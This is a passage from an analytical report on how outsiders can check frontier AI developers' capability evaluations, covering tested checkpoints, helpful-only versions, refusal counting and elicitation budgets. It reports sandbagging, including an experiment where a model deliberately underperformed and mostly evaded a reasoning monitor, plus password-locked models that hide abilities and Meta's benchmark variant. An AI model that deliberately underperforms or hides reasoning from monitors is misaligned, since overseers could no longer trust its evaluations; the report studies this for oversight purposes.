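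Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many variants and that the one on LMArena was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta had not told people that the results didn't apply to the model they could download.

Chen had mentioned the aggressive settings and Meta had mentioned the experimental version, so a careful reader could have spotted both mismatches by asking whether the developer had tested the final version. Both companies were advertising ability, so they gained from testing a stronger version than the one they released. In a danger test, using a stronger version would make the result more cautious. The safety concern is that a developer might test a weaker checkpoint than the one it releases, and neither episode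 is evidence that a developer has done that.

### How the latest system cards identify versions

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, reports results from the final snapshots unless it says otherwise. For its most serious risks, Anthropic generally tests several snapshots during training, then judges the risk from the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Looking at the trend should help the company notice a suspicious late drop in scores, but it leaves more to judgement than a fixed rule such as reporting the highest score.

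The card is less clear about individual tests. In its summary of the findings on catastrophic risks, Anthropic says that it ran all the evaluations "in this section" on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it says that several biology test scores come from an earlier helpful-only version, because refusals were lowering the results. These statements conflict if "this section" means the whole chapter on those risks. That is the natural reading, since the summary contains no tests.

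The conflict affects a result close to a threshold. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 for "Claude Mythos 5.1", against a level of 0.80 that it considers notable. The passage giving the scores does not name the snapshot, and a small difference between snapshots could put the lower score below 0.80. That matters little this time, because Anthropic already applies the safeguards meant for a model with that level of ability. Anthropic does rely on the model falling short in its tests related to novel weapons, and it specifies that it ran the automated ones on the final version.

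The experts who probed the model for help with weapons generally used a snapshot that Anthropic describes as "earlier (but representative)". Anthropic could support the claim that it was representative by running the same test on that snapshot and the released model and publishing both scores.

The card for Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, saw no meaningful differences between the new card's introduction and those of earlier cards. The rule about final snapshots was in the September card's introduction, so it probably still applies.

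OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the scores it gives for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, could therefore have two different scores on the same test, both correct. To compare Astra with Sol as it was at launch, a reader needs the scores in Sol's own system card and has to check that the test hasn't changed.

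OpenAI also keeps a dated change log, which helps readers tell whether it reran any tests. On 22 September, 19 days after publication, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The same day, it noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. That answer covers the assessors as a group, so a reader still needs to know which version was tested for each published finding.

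For Google DeepMind, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* covers only the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is too old to represent the company's present practice. The study also reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both used an early variant of the virology test, with slightly different questions from the final one. An outsider who ran the final test on exactly the right checkpoint could therefore still get a different score.

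### What an outsider can rerun

An outsider can run a public test on the released model, as Epoch did with o3. If the developer offers dated versions through its API, the outsider can also run the test on two of them with identical prompts and settings. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, something changed between those versions. The general model name is unreliable for this comparison because the developer may redirect it to a newer version at any time. With a downloadable model such as Maverick, the outsider can keep a copy that will not change.

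Safeguards can spoil such a rerun. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 per cent. Even professional testers could not readily tell which model was answering, so a low score might have reflected Opus 4.8's performance more than Fable's.

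These methods only work on versions that the developer has made available. LMArena could settle the argument about Llama 4 because it had run the experimental version on its own site and kept the answers and votes. Epoch had no such records for the o3 of December 2024. If a developer tests a checkpoint in June, trains it further and releases the result in August, outsiders cannot query the June checkpoint.

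Matching the developer's score would not show which checkpoint the developer tested, because different models can get the same score, as OpenAI's o1 and o3 did on the easier form of the virology test. To show which checkpoint produced a reported score, the developer would need a log from the day of the test that identifies the exact weights, for instance by a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the weights file).

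## Checking claims about helpful-only and safeguard-removed versions

Even when a log identifies the exact weights a developer tested, the model may have scored low on a dangerous task only because it refused to do it. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33 per cent on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make biological weapons, below the expert baseline of 80 per cent. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent.

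Those percentages correspond to 38 and 54 questions, so reluctance may have cost Astra up to 16 correct answers. Nobody can tell from the results how many of the 16 it could really have answered. If s is the share of questions the model got right and r is the share it declined, its score without refusals would lie somewhere between s and s + r. A developer can therefore say that a model falls short of a threshold T, whatever it refused, only if

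s + r < T.

Astra meets this condition on a test of 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols. It scored 41.36 per cent, or 45.37 per cent with refusals counted as correct, against a threshold of 54 per cent. It doesn't meet the condition on the 60 questions about weapons. OpenAI treats the model as having reached its High level for biological risk.

SecureBio, the maker of the Virology Capabilities Test, instead leaves refused questions out of some of its scores. On the 60 questions, that method would give 38 out of 44, or about 86 per cent. It assumes that the refused questions were about as hard as the rest, which may be wrong if the model refuses the most specialised ones.

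Counting refusals as correct means that training a model to be more cautious makes it look more capable. OpenAI found that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some tests, and it attributes the resulting jumps in score mostly to safety training. The adjusted score can also be too low, because OpenAI uses automated probes to spot refusals, and an evasive answer that a probe misses counts as an ordinary mistake.

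Testing a version that doesn't refuse avoids much of this guesswork. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign, the finished model refused, so its results didn't measure its ability. A helpful-only version attempted the tasks and performed well below the level needed to run such a campaign by itself.

### Filters, refusal training and further fine-tuning

Developers can produce a version "without safeguards" in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

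The simplest way to make a safeguard-removed version is to switch off the filters that run outside the model, such as Fable's safety classifier. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the model still refuses whatever it learned to refuse in training. Anthropic's Mythos models, which have Fable's weights but looser safeguards, are close to this kind of version.

In one passage of its system card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards and reflects the model's underlying capabilities". Elsewhere, it says that Mythos has more permissive safeguards than Fable and that refusals were lowering scores on some biology tests. A reader who saw only the first passage might wrongly assume that the tests had measured everything Mythos 5.1 could do.

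A helpful-only model has different weights, because the developer omits or reduces the training that teaches refusal, to varying degrees. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card defines a helpful-only version as one without any safeguards. Three weeks later, its Claude Opus 5.5 card described a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training", which could mean that Anthropic removed most of that training or only some of it. The reduction may also cover only one subject. OpenAI calls the helpful-only checkpoints of Astra that it gave SecureBio "bio-railfree", so judging by the name, they might still refuse to help with hacking.

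A developer can also fine-tune the finished model until it stops refusing. This version starts from the released model's weights, but the extra training can damage other abilities. If the training includes practice on dangerous tasks, it can also make the model better at them than the released version is. Testing a model trained this way helps estimate what an attacker with the weights could achieve, but it no longer measures what the released model can do. Developers may call this kind of version "helpful-only" too, so a reader can't tell from the label how they made it.

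### Taking apart "we tested a helpful-only version"

A developer could truthfully write this sentence after running one test on a weak, half-compliant model from two months before release. To judge whether the sentence supports a claim about the released model, a reader needs answers to four questions.

**Does it match the released model in ability?** The best evidence would be both versions' scores on harmless tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous ones, such as ordinary molecular biology or debugging. Neither version has much reason to refuse these tasks, so a gap in scores would suggest a difference in ability. The comparison needs many questions, because small samples leave a lot to chance. If each version gets about half of 100 questions right, their scores can differ by up to about 14 percentage points through chance alone (at the usual 95 per cent level). With 800 questions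 the margin falls to about 5 points, and comparing the versions question by question can narrow it further. The test must also be neither too easy nor too hard, since two models that both score zero could still differ greatly in ability.

**Which evaluations used it?** The developer can answer this by labeling each score with the version tested. Saying only that it used "multiple snapshots" isn't enough, because the reader needs to know which version produced the low score the developer is relying on. If the developer ran both versions on a test, it should publish both results.

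**How often did it still refuse?** Helpful-only models sometimes refuse. For each evaluation, the developer can publish the number of refusals and attempts, and the rule for deciding what counted as a refusal. A reader could then apply the inequality above. An average across all evaluations would be much less useful, because a model that refuses 2 per cent of tasks overall could refuse a third of the tasks in one test.

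Even a count of zero refusals does not rule out sandbagging, since a model can deliberately give a wrong answer without refusing. OpenAI tested whether Astra could do this by instructing it to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it underperforms on its own initiative, but it does show that counting refusals would miss such behaviour if it occurred.

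**Was the helpful-only version made from the final checkpoint?** A helpful-only model can't be identical to the released one, so readers need to know where the two versions separated and what training each received afterwards. If the developer made the helpful-only version in June and spent July improving the main model's scientific reasoning, the helpful-only version lacks that improvement. Good evidence would be a log entry that names the parent checkpoint, ideally by its hash, and lists the later training of both versions.

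### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI's card for Astra and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, both published in September 2026, answer some of these questions in their accounts of dangerous-capability testing.

| Question | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it match in ability? | Scores for both versions on four biology tests | Calls the snapshot used with human participants "representative" |
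| Which evaluations used it? | Biology tests for the Critical level, and some of SecureBio's tests | Most expert red-teaming and human trials, "several" scores on tests about known biological weapons, and the influence-campaign test |
| How often did it refuse? | Not stated for the helpful-only version | "Occasionally", on a "small fraction" of biology tasks |
| Which checkpoint was it made from? | Not stated | An earlier snapshot, with no date |

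The most useful evidence here is OpenAI's scores for both Astra and its helpful-only version on tests for the company's Critical level of biological risk, which concerns help with new and highly dangerous threats. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein called SHP2, Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. On predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter cells carrying a given receptor, they scored 0.42 and 0.45. The helpful-only version also did slightly better at forecasting mutations in viruses that infect bacteria, with an error of 12.58 against 13.13. Neither version reached OpenAI's threshold on any of these tests.

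Of these tests, SHP2 comes closest to comparing the versions on a harmless task, since OpenAI says that predicting this protein's behaviour is not itself a biological threat. Refusals therefore probably don't explain the scores. The helpful-only version did slightly worse, which may mean it is a little weaker than the released model, or may be noise. The differences across the tests are small and go in both directions, so they don't suggest a large loss of ability. But three tests are too few to show that the two versions are equally capable, and both scored zero on the fourth, which asked them to predict which proteins would bind.

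For SHP2, OpenAI's results table gives the higher of the two scores, which is the right choice when a developer is arguing that a model falls short. OpenAI is less clear about another test in the group, on viral shells used in gene therapy. It says it reports helpful-only results in areas where it trained its models to refuse, but it gives only one score for this test, 0.528, and attributes it to Astra without specifying the version, so a reader can't be sure which one produced it.

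OpenAI doesn't mention a helpful-only version in its account of its own cyber tests. This matters little for its main conclusion, because it already rates Astra at the Critical level for cyber, and refusals can't explain a high score. But some of Astra's failures could be due to refusals. For example, Irregular reported that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in one of Irregular's test suites. Anyone relying on that result would need to know whether Astra had refused any of them.

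Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical and biological weapons. It bases this on the model's poor performance, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration (knowing how far to trust its own estimates) and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Expert red-teamers, most of whom used the helpful-only version, saw several of these weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the weaknesses "may be more pronounced" in that version.

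If the helpful-only version makes more mistakes than the released model, the red-teaming understated what the released model could do on the points Anthropic uses to rule out the higher risk level. But Anthropic's conclusion doesn't rest on the helpful-only version alone. Anthropic also saw some of the same problems in Mythos 5.1 itself, and ran its automated tests for novel weapons on the final version.

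Refusal counts would make one red-teaming result easier to interpret. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it zero for usefulness. The third expert may have chosen harder problems or had stricter standards, or the model may have given less help than it could. Anthropic believes that the occasional refusals and underperformance did not significantly affect its conclusions, but nobody outside the company can check this without counts for each exercise.

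Anthropic also used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 in the influence-campaign test, and it scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk from harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test was too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets. Testing the helpful-only version was useful here because refusals could have hidden the worrying score.

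### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

The evidence on the other three companies is about a year older and covers what they gave outside testers, which may differ from what they used themselves. The Future of Life Institute compared 2025 models and recorded the highest level of access each company said it had granted.

Google DeepMind reported giving outside testers a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the safety filters disabled. That version still had its refusal training, so a low score in their tests could reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

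For Grok 4, xAI reported access to a "helpful-only or base model". A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, so it may do badly on a long task that a helpful-only model could finish. The survey combined the two in one answer, so a reader can't tell which one the testers had. xAI also said it had released the same version it used in its final round of safety evaluations. Either that round didn't use a helpful-only model or xAI was using "version" loosely.

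The entry for Meta's Llama 4 reads "Not Mentioned". A reader should record this as missing information rather than conclude that Meta gave nobody a version with fewer safeguards. For all three companies, the comparison doesn't cover whether a helpful-only version matched the released model's ability, what it still refused, or which checkpoint it was trained from. It also can't show what the companies have disclosed about newer models.

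### What outside testers could confirm

SecureBio asks developers for snapshots without safety filters or safety fine-tuning, and promises to disclose which configuration it had for each evaluation. The EU's Code of Practice lists versions with the fewest safety mitigations among its examples of adequate access for outside evaluators.

SecureBio's results on Astra show why each score needs a label saying which version was tested. According to OpenAI, SecureBio received an ordinary pre-release checkpoint, helpful-only checkpoints and two configurations with safeguards. The ordinary checkpoint scored 57.8 per cent on a virology test, with refused questions left out, the highest score SecureBio had seen. On a test of rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, the helpful-only version reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6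 Sol. On a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the helpful-only versions of Astra and Sol scored almost the same, at 0.728 and 0.726.

The last comparison is the cleanest, because both models were helpful-only and a difference in refusal training is less likely to have distorted it.

An outside tester with both versions can answer more of the four questions than a tester with only one. It can count refusals in its own transcripts and compare the versions on harmless tasks. But SecureBio would need OpenAI's records to know which checkpoint the helpful-only versions came from.

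METR has also had such a version. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, cite 2026 work by both METR and SecureBio on helpful-only or "rail-free" models. But you can't tell from a tester's name which version it received for a particular test. For its September observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR relied on "API access" and information from Anthropic, and a developer can provide any of these versions through an API.

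The public record is even vaguer about government institutes. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that at least one outside evaluator of GPT-5 had used a helpful-only or base model. Its evaluators included the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which both tested biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. This information doesn't match evaluators to versions, so it can't show that either institute had the helpful-only one.

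### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI went further in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Users can run such a model without filters and train away its refusals, so OpenAI had to consider what a capable attacker might turn it into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to do what such an attacker would.

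The researchers worked with the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Besides removing its refusals, they trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and on capture-the-flag challenges for cybersecurity. This version was meant to be more capable in those fields than the released model, whereas a helpful-only model only needs its refusals removed.

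The resulting models still did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High level in both fields. Compared with other downloadable models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capability available to the public, but not substantially. OpenAI used these findings in deciding to release the weights.

Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, examined the method before release. OpenAI gave them a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and test set-up. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. Among other changes, it added training data on fixing laboratory protocols and replaced an outdated virology test. The reviewers could judge whether the method was sound, but they did not repeat the training.

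Other researchers can attempt that, because they have the same weights. They can fine-tune the model with different data or a larger budget, and if their version does better than OpenAI's, then OpenAI's estimate of the worst case was too low. They can't reproduce the study exactly without its private training data, and a serious attempt needs a lot of computing power and expertise. But they don't have to ask OpenAI for a special version or trust its account of which checkpoint that version came from. With Astra or Mythos 5.1, outsiders can test only the versions the developer chooses to give them.

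## Judging how hard the developer tried

A developer can test the final checkpoint, in a version that refuses nothing, and still report a low score because the testers wrote poor instructions, left out a tool or stopped too soon. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved performance by the same amount as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

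### What each method can change

The easiest way to get more out of a model is to improve the prompt. METR's guidelines on elicitation (2024) list failures that have little to do with ability. A model may claim that it can't use the internet when it can, leave half the task for someone else, or give up with most of its budget unused. A few lines of instruction may fix some of these. Worked examples, which are solved problems placed before the real one, show the model what form an answer should take. They help most when the model knows the answer but would otherwise write it in a form that the scoring program rejects.

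A model can do some tasks only with tools. With a Python interpreter, it can run a calculation that it would get wrong by reasoning alone, and with a command line it can try an attack and see what happens. The harness controls how the model uses its tools over a long task. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness may replace earlier steps with a summary. METR points out that a summary can be too short, losing a detail the model needs later, or so long that the model runs out of room. A harness that suits one task may therefore make the model perform worse on another.

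The token budget limits how long the model can work. Testers often set one limit on reasoning each time the harness calls the model and another on the whole attempt, and a system card may mention only one. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call and, on most tests, between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt. A developer that reports only a "high" reasoning setting hasn't told readers the limit for the whole attempt.

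Testers can also give the model more chances by restarting it from scratch several times or letting it submit another answer within the same attempt. In the AISI study, resubmitting raised scores by about 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was larger when the testers told the model whether each answer was right (25 points) than when they didn't (9 points).

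Fine-tuning is the most powerful method, but its results are the hardest to interpret. It can teach a model to follow instructions, use tools and stop refusing, and it may bring out abilities that prompts have not. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, notes that people have found hidden abilities in models long after release. But when testers train a model enough on dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did in its gpt-oss study, they add new abilities as well as revealing existing ones.

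These methods depend on one another. When AISI raised its token budgets, it also gave the models a way to summarise earlier work, because a model with a full context window can't do much with more tokens. A developer that says it "quadrupled the budget" may have changed very little if its harness couldn't use the extra tokens.

### Why effort has no single unit

Readers would like one number for effort, and developers could supply several. Each of them measures something different.

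Staff time is the easiest measure of effort to check, because a company has timesheets. METR hoped a small, experienced team could carry out its 2024 procedure within a month, which gives a rough sense of scale. But a skilled tester may need only a day to find something a novice would miss after a month of work. Testers can also have a language model rewrite their prompts, so one day of staff time may now cover hundreds of variants.

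Compute is also easy to record, in tokens or dollars, but a model stuck in a loop uses as many tokens as one making progress. The total needs to be split between the search for a good set-up and the final test, because a developer could spend heavily on running one bad harness thousands of times.

The number of configurations tried is a better measure of the search, but fifty prompts that differ by only one word still count as fifty configurations. If the developer keeps a record of every configuration it tried and discarded, an auditor can see whether it explored different ideas.

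The gain over a plain baseline measures the results of a developer's effort rather than the inputs. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* describes a common scale for this, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same improvement. It would let a reader compare the gain from a better prompt in a biology evaluation with the gain from a better harness in a hacking evaluation. Calculating it requires knowing how scores rise with training compute, which outsiders seldom know for a new model.

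A gain can also mislead because its size depends on the baseline. It will be large if testers start from a weak baseline and small if their ordinary harness is already excellent. The reader needs to know how much the team missed, and the gain doesn't show this. If the baseline scores 10 and the best set-up scores 40, the gain is 30 points whether the model could have reached 45 or 90.

Nobody can observe that shortfall directly in an ordinary model, but testers can measure their skill on a model built for the purpose. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. METR recommends using such "password-locked" models to check an evaluation procedure. If a developer's team recovered most of the hidden ability, that would be better evidence of competence than the number of staff days spent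 on testing. It would still be imperfect, since an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that nobody has noticed.

METR also asks testers to sign a declaration that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, a different team then tries to do so. The declaration records a judgement by the testers that someone else can later show to be wrong.

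Given a choice, a reader should ask for both the record of configurations and the baseline score. The hours worked and the computing bill help rule out a minimal effort, but they can't show that a large effort was done well.

### The curve of score against budget

The strongest public check on whether testers did enough covers only one of these methods, the token budget. Testers let the model work for a long time, record when each attempt succeeds, and plot the share of successful attempts against the tokens used.

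For a test that the model either passes or fails, let sᵢ be 1 if attempt i eventually succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens it had used when it succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues define the curve for N attempts as

S(t) = (1/N) × the sum of sᵢ over all attempts with κᵢ ≤ t.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. Three succeed, after 4 million, 20 million and 60 million tokens, and the other two never do. The developer would report a success rate of 20 per cent if it stopped each attempt at 10 million tokens, and 60 per cent if it stopped at 100 million. One set of long runs is enough to plot the success rate against the token limit, provided the limit doesn't affect how the model uses its tokens. Once the developer has done those runs, publishing the curve takes little extra work.

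The gain of up to 59 per cent mentioned earlier was measured on AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long, multi-step attack. It came from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. OpenAI notes in its playbook that scores were still rising at the larger budget. If the 59 per cent is a relative gain, a model that completed 10 steps with the smaller budget would complete about 16 with the larger one.

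One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped at 10 million could have truthfully reported that its model never finished the attack.

The curve can't fall, because a success at 4 million tokens still counts at 100 million. The same set-up would therefore score at least as high with more tokens as it did at the developer's limit. If the curve is still rising at the limit, some successes came shortly before the testers stopped, and more would probably have come soon after. The developer should then call its score a lower bound.

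McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the curve is rising at the limit T by comparing it with the score at half that budget:

g = [S(T) − S(T/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The paper treats anything below 1 as weak growth, which means the last doubling of tokens added less than about 0.3 points. By this measure, three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at 50 million. A reader can apply the formula to any system card that gives scores at the full token budget and at half of it.

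The threshold is stricter than most tests can support. Five attempts at each of 71 challenges make 355 attempts, so 0.3 points is about one success, and a single lucky run could decide whether the curve counts as flat.

The benefit of extra budget also varies widely between subjects. The table gives the average gains that McFadyen and colleagues found from exceeding the largest budget in common use. The last column gives the equivalent gain per tenfold increase in budget, assuming steady growth on a logarithmic scale.

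| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

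The raw gain on Terminal-Bench looks negligible, but the extended budget was less than one and a half times the usual one, and all six models were still improving when the testers stopped. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gains differed greatly between models. HealthBench is the clearest case in which more tokens hardly helped. AISI suggests that budget matters most where a model can check its own work, as it can by running code or trying an exploit. A developer whose model's scores on medical questions barely rise with more tokens can't assume that it gave the model enough tokens in its hacking tests.

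A flat curve is weaker evidence than a rising one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off on The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had run out of ability and Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps. A curve can also level off because the harness loses track of the task or a time limit ends the run. So a flat curve shows that more tokens wouldn't have helped with that harness, but a better harness might have produced a different curve.

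The token budget affects trends as well as single scores. AISI estimates time horizons for its narrower cyber tasks at 80 per cent reliability. At the frontier of the models it studied, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Progress over the past year also looked about 60 per cent faster at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. A developer that uses the same budget in every system card may therefore understate each new model's capabilities by more than the last one's, even though a fixed budget seems the fair way to compare models.

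But the token budget made little difference for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI found that both solved nearly all of the longest tasks in that suite even with 2.5 million tokens. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, so the test was too easy for them.

Cost is a poor excuse for a short run. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens made about 8 per cent of the tasks solvable. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 challenges would cost about $3,550. But success rose by a similar amount with each doubling of the budget, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. A developer has to stop somewhere, and it can fairly cite cost as the reason if it also publishes how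 much success rose with each increase in budget.

### How to run an elicitation experiment

Testers who keep trying new prompts on the same questions will eventually find one that happens to suit those questions. They can also stop whenever they like, and a developer that hopes for a low score has a reason to stop early. A sound procedure uses one set of questions to search for a prompt and another to measure the result, and it sets in advance when the search will end.

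AISI's protocol asks researchers to choose a suitable baseline, run a pilot study and keep test material from leaking into the search. They also have to report methods that failed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, builds on that protocol. The network joins government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and wrote the guidance for outside evaluators, though a developer could follow most of it. Combined with METR's guidelines, it gives roughly this sequence:

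1. Write down the ability in question, the baseline, the scoring rule and the conditions for stopping, and have someone approve them before the model arrives.
2. Divide the test items into three separate groups: two to five for informal exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final result.
3. Try out the set-up on the exploratory items and look for bugs.
4. Improve the prompts, tools and harness on the tuning items, recording each change, the reason for it and its effect.
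5. Stop when the agreed conditions are met, and run the chosen set-up on the final items, which nobody has looked at during tuning.
6. Read the failed attempts and explain each one.

The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and they can leave very few questions for the final test. If a developer starts with 100 questions, the final group might contain 24. For a model with a true success rate of 50 per cent, the measured rate would then have a standard error of about 10 points. A developer with a small test may need to write more questions to have enough for both tuning and measurement.

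METR's guidelines contain an explicit stopping rule. Testers keep working on the tuning items until they have dealt with every "spurious" failure, such as a refusal, a formatting mistake or a crash. Before stopping, they must also address every major type of remaining failure or, if new types keep appearing as they fix old ones, the five most important causes. In the final test, they may fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the task as a success. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, still count as failures.

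This rule bases the end of the search on what went wrong, which is better than ending it on a set date. It still leaves room for judgement, because a tester who wants a low score can classify a fixable failure as a real one. METR recommends having a third party read the transcripts of the failed runs and check the classification. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses, which it had not yet tried in a full evaluation.

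A developer could add a condition on budget. For instance, it could promise to keep doubling the token limit until a doubling raises the score by less than a stated number of points, or until the limit reaches the most that the assumed attacker could afford. AISI is working on similar "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more computing still lets a model complete new tasks.

Registering the plan in advance makes it harder for a developer to change its rule for when to stop testing. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations. A time-stamped plan lets a reader compare what the developer promised with what it did. Without one, a developer that stopped at the first reassuring score could later claim it had planned to stop there.

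### The charge of under-elicitation

In 2025, Stein-Perlman argued that companies did this work badly and hid most of it. His main example was the result on AI research tasks described earlier, where METR got the same model to score more than twice as high as Anthropic did. Anthropic attributed the difference to "internal infrastructural differences" and said it aimed to reduce them. That phrase could cover anything from a slower machine to a much worse harness.

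He also objected that OpenAI and Anthropic gave models only one attempt at such tasks. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because it expected it to be easy to improve a model that succeeded 10 per cent of the time. That reasoning was sound, and a developer that drops such a rule ought to explain why. Google DeepMind's recalculated research score, described earlier, shows how much the number of attempts can affect a result.

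His starkest example came from Meta. Its researchers tested models on cyber tasks without tools or step-by-step reasoning, got low scores, and concluded that the models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. When other researchers added both, the score on one test rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Meta later acknowledged the omission as a limitation but used the same method again.

Stein-Perlman called his examples cherry-picked and said that public information didn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples establish that large shortfalls happened, but not how large a typical shortfall was. His complaint about disclosure is easier to confirm, since anyone can read the reports and see what is missing.

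Developers have a reasonable case for not making the maximum effort on every test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that developers choose their methods according to their resources, the abilities they expect the model to have and how they plan to release it. A small model that fails the easy version of a test by a wide margin doesn't need a month of harness design. OpenAI says that building a special harness for every task and system would best draw out a model's abilities but is currently impractical. Both arguments justify less effort only if the developer reports how much effort it made and how far the score fell below the threshold.

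Training methods may also have narrowed the gap. In the discussion around *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one contributor guesses that the gap has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. The reason given is that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, already brings out most of the ability that is easy to elicit. The guess covers only tasks like those in training, at the same token budget, and the contributor allows that models may still do worse than they could on messier work. AISI's curves are consistent with clever prompts adding less than they used to, but they also show that tokens beyond the usual budget add more with each generation of models.

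Disclosure has improved unevenly. For late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the elicitation methods that eight developers reported:

- Anthropic, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported flexible token limits, a code editor and a terminal in its cyber tests. In tests on biological and other weapons, it revised prompts after studying the model's failures.
- OpenAI, for GPT-5, reported 12 attempts at each cyber challenge. It also used fine-tuning, special harnesses and prompts "where relevant", but its system card did not specify which tests they applied to.
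- Google DeepMind, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, reported 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests. For AI research tasks, it gave both 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours.
- For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the entry is "Not Mentioned".

Google DeepMind's two figures for AI research are a good example of useful detail. Both add up to about 32 hours, so a reader can tell that the company split the same working time into many short attempts in one case and fewer long ones in the other. The institute's other comparison from 2025 listed neither tools nor repeated attempts for Google DeepMind. Either the company had published more in the meantime or the compilers had read more of its publications.

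A list of methods is still a poor measure of effort. A developer that tried one prompt revision and one that tried five hundred could both report "iterative prompting". None of the entries includes the gain over a baseline or how much results changed as the budget grew.

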